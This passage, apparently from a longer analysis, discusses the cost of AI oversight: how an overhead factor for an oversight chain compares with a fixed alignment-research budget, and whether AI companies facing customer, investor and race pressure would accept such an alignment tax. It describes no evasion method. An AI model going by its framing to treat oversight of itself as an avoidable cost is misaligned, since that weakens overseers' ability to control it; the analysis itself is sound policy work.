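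Alignment research may keep pace on a constant share of a company's resources, such as 5%, if AI makes each researcher far more productive. But that share doesn't cover a chain in which oversight takes a fixed multiple of the training cost. With an overhead factor of 2, half of the money goes to oversight. A company that never spent more than 5% could afford a factor of only about 1.05.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether companies would accept losses for the sake of oversight. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic may lose 5–7% of its revenue because of its measures against copying. This shows that a company will accept a noticeable loss for something it values, but these measures also protect Anthropic's lead, while oversight would reduce it. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay, but IBTimes Australia's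 *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* observed that the companies' product releases in early October "did not look like a pause".

Customers give companies little encouragement to accept an alignment tax. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that in 2026 businesses turned to cheap Chinese models for some of their work, and that some users objected to the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The companies' investors also expect enormous growth. Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* cites a projection that Anthropic's revenue will rise from $53 billion in 2026 to $636 billion in 2030, and notes that companies in this market can lose a lead quickly. A company under this pressure would find it easier to accept the tax in the low case than in the middle one.

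A longer lead might not change its mind. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. Many seemed to think a larger lead is always better. A company that thinks this way would never see any of its lead as available for oversight, so it would have to decide how many months it is willing to lose before the chain starts.
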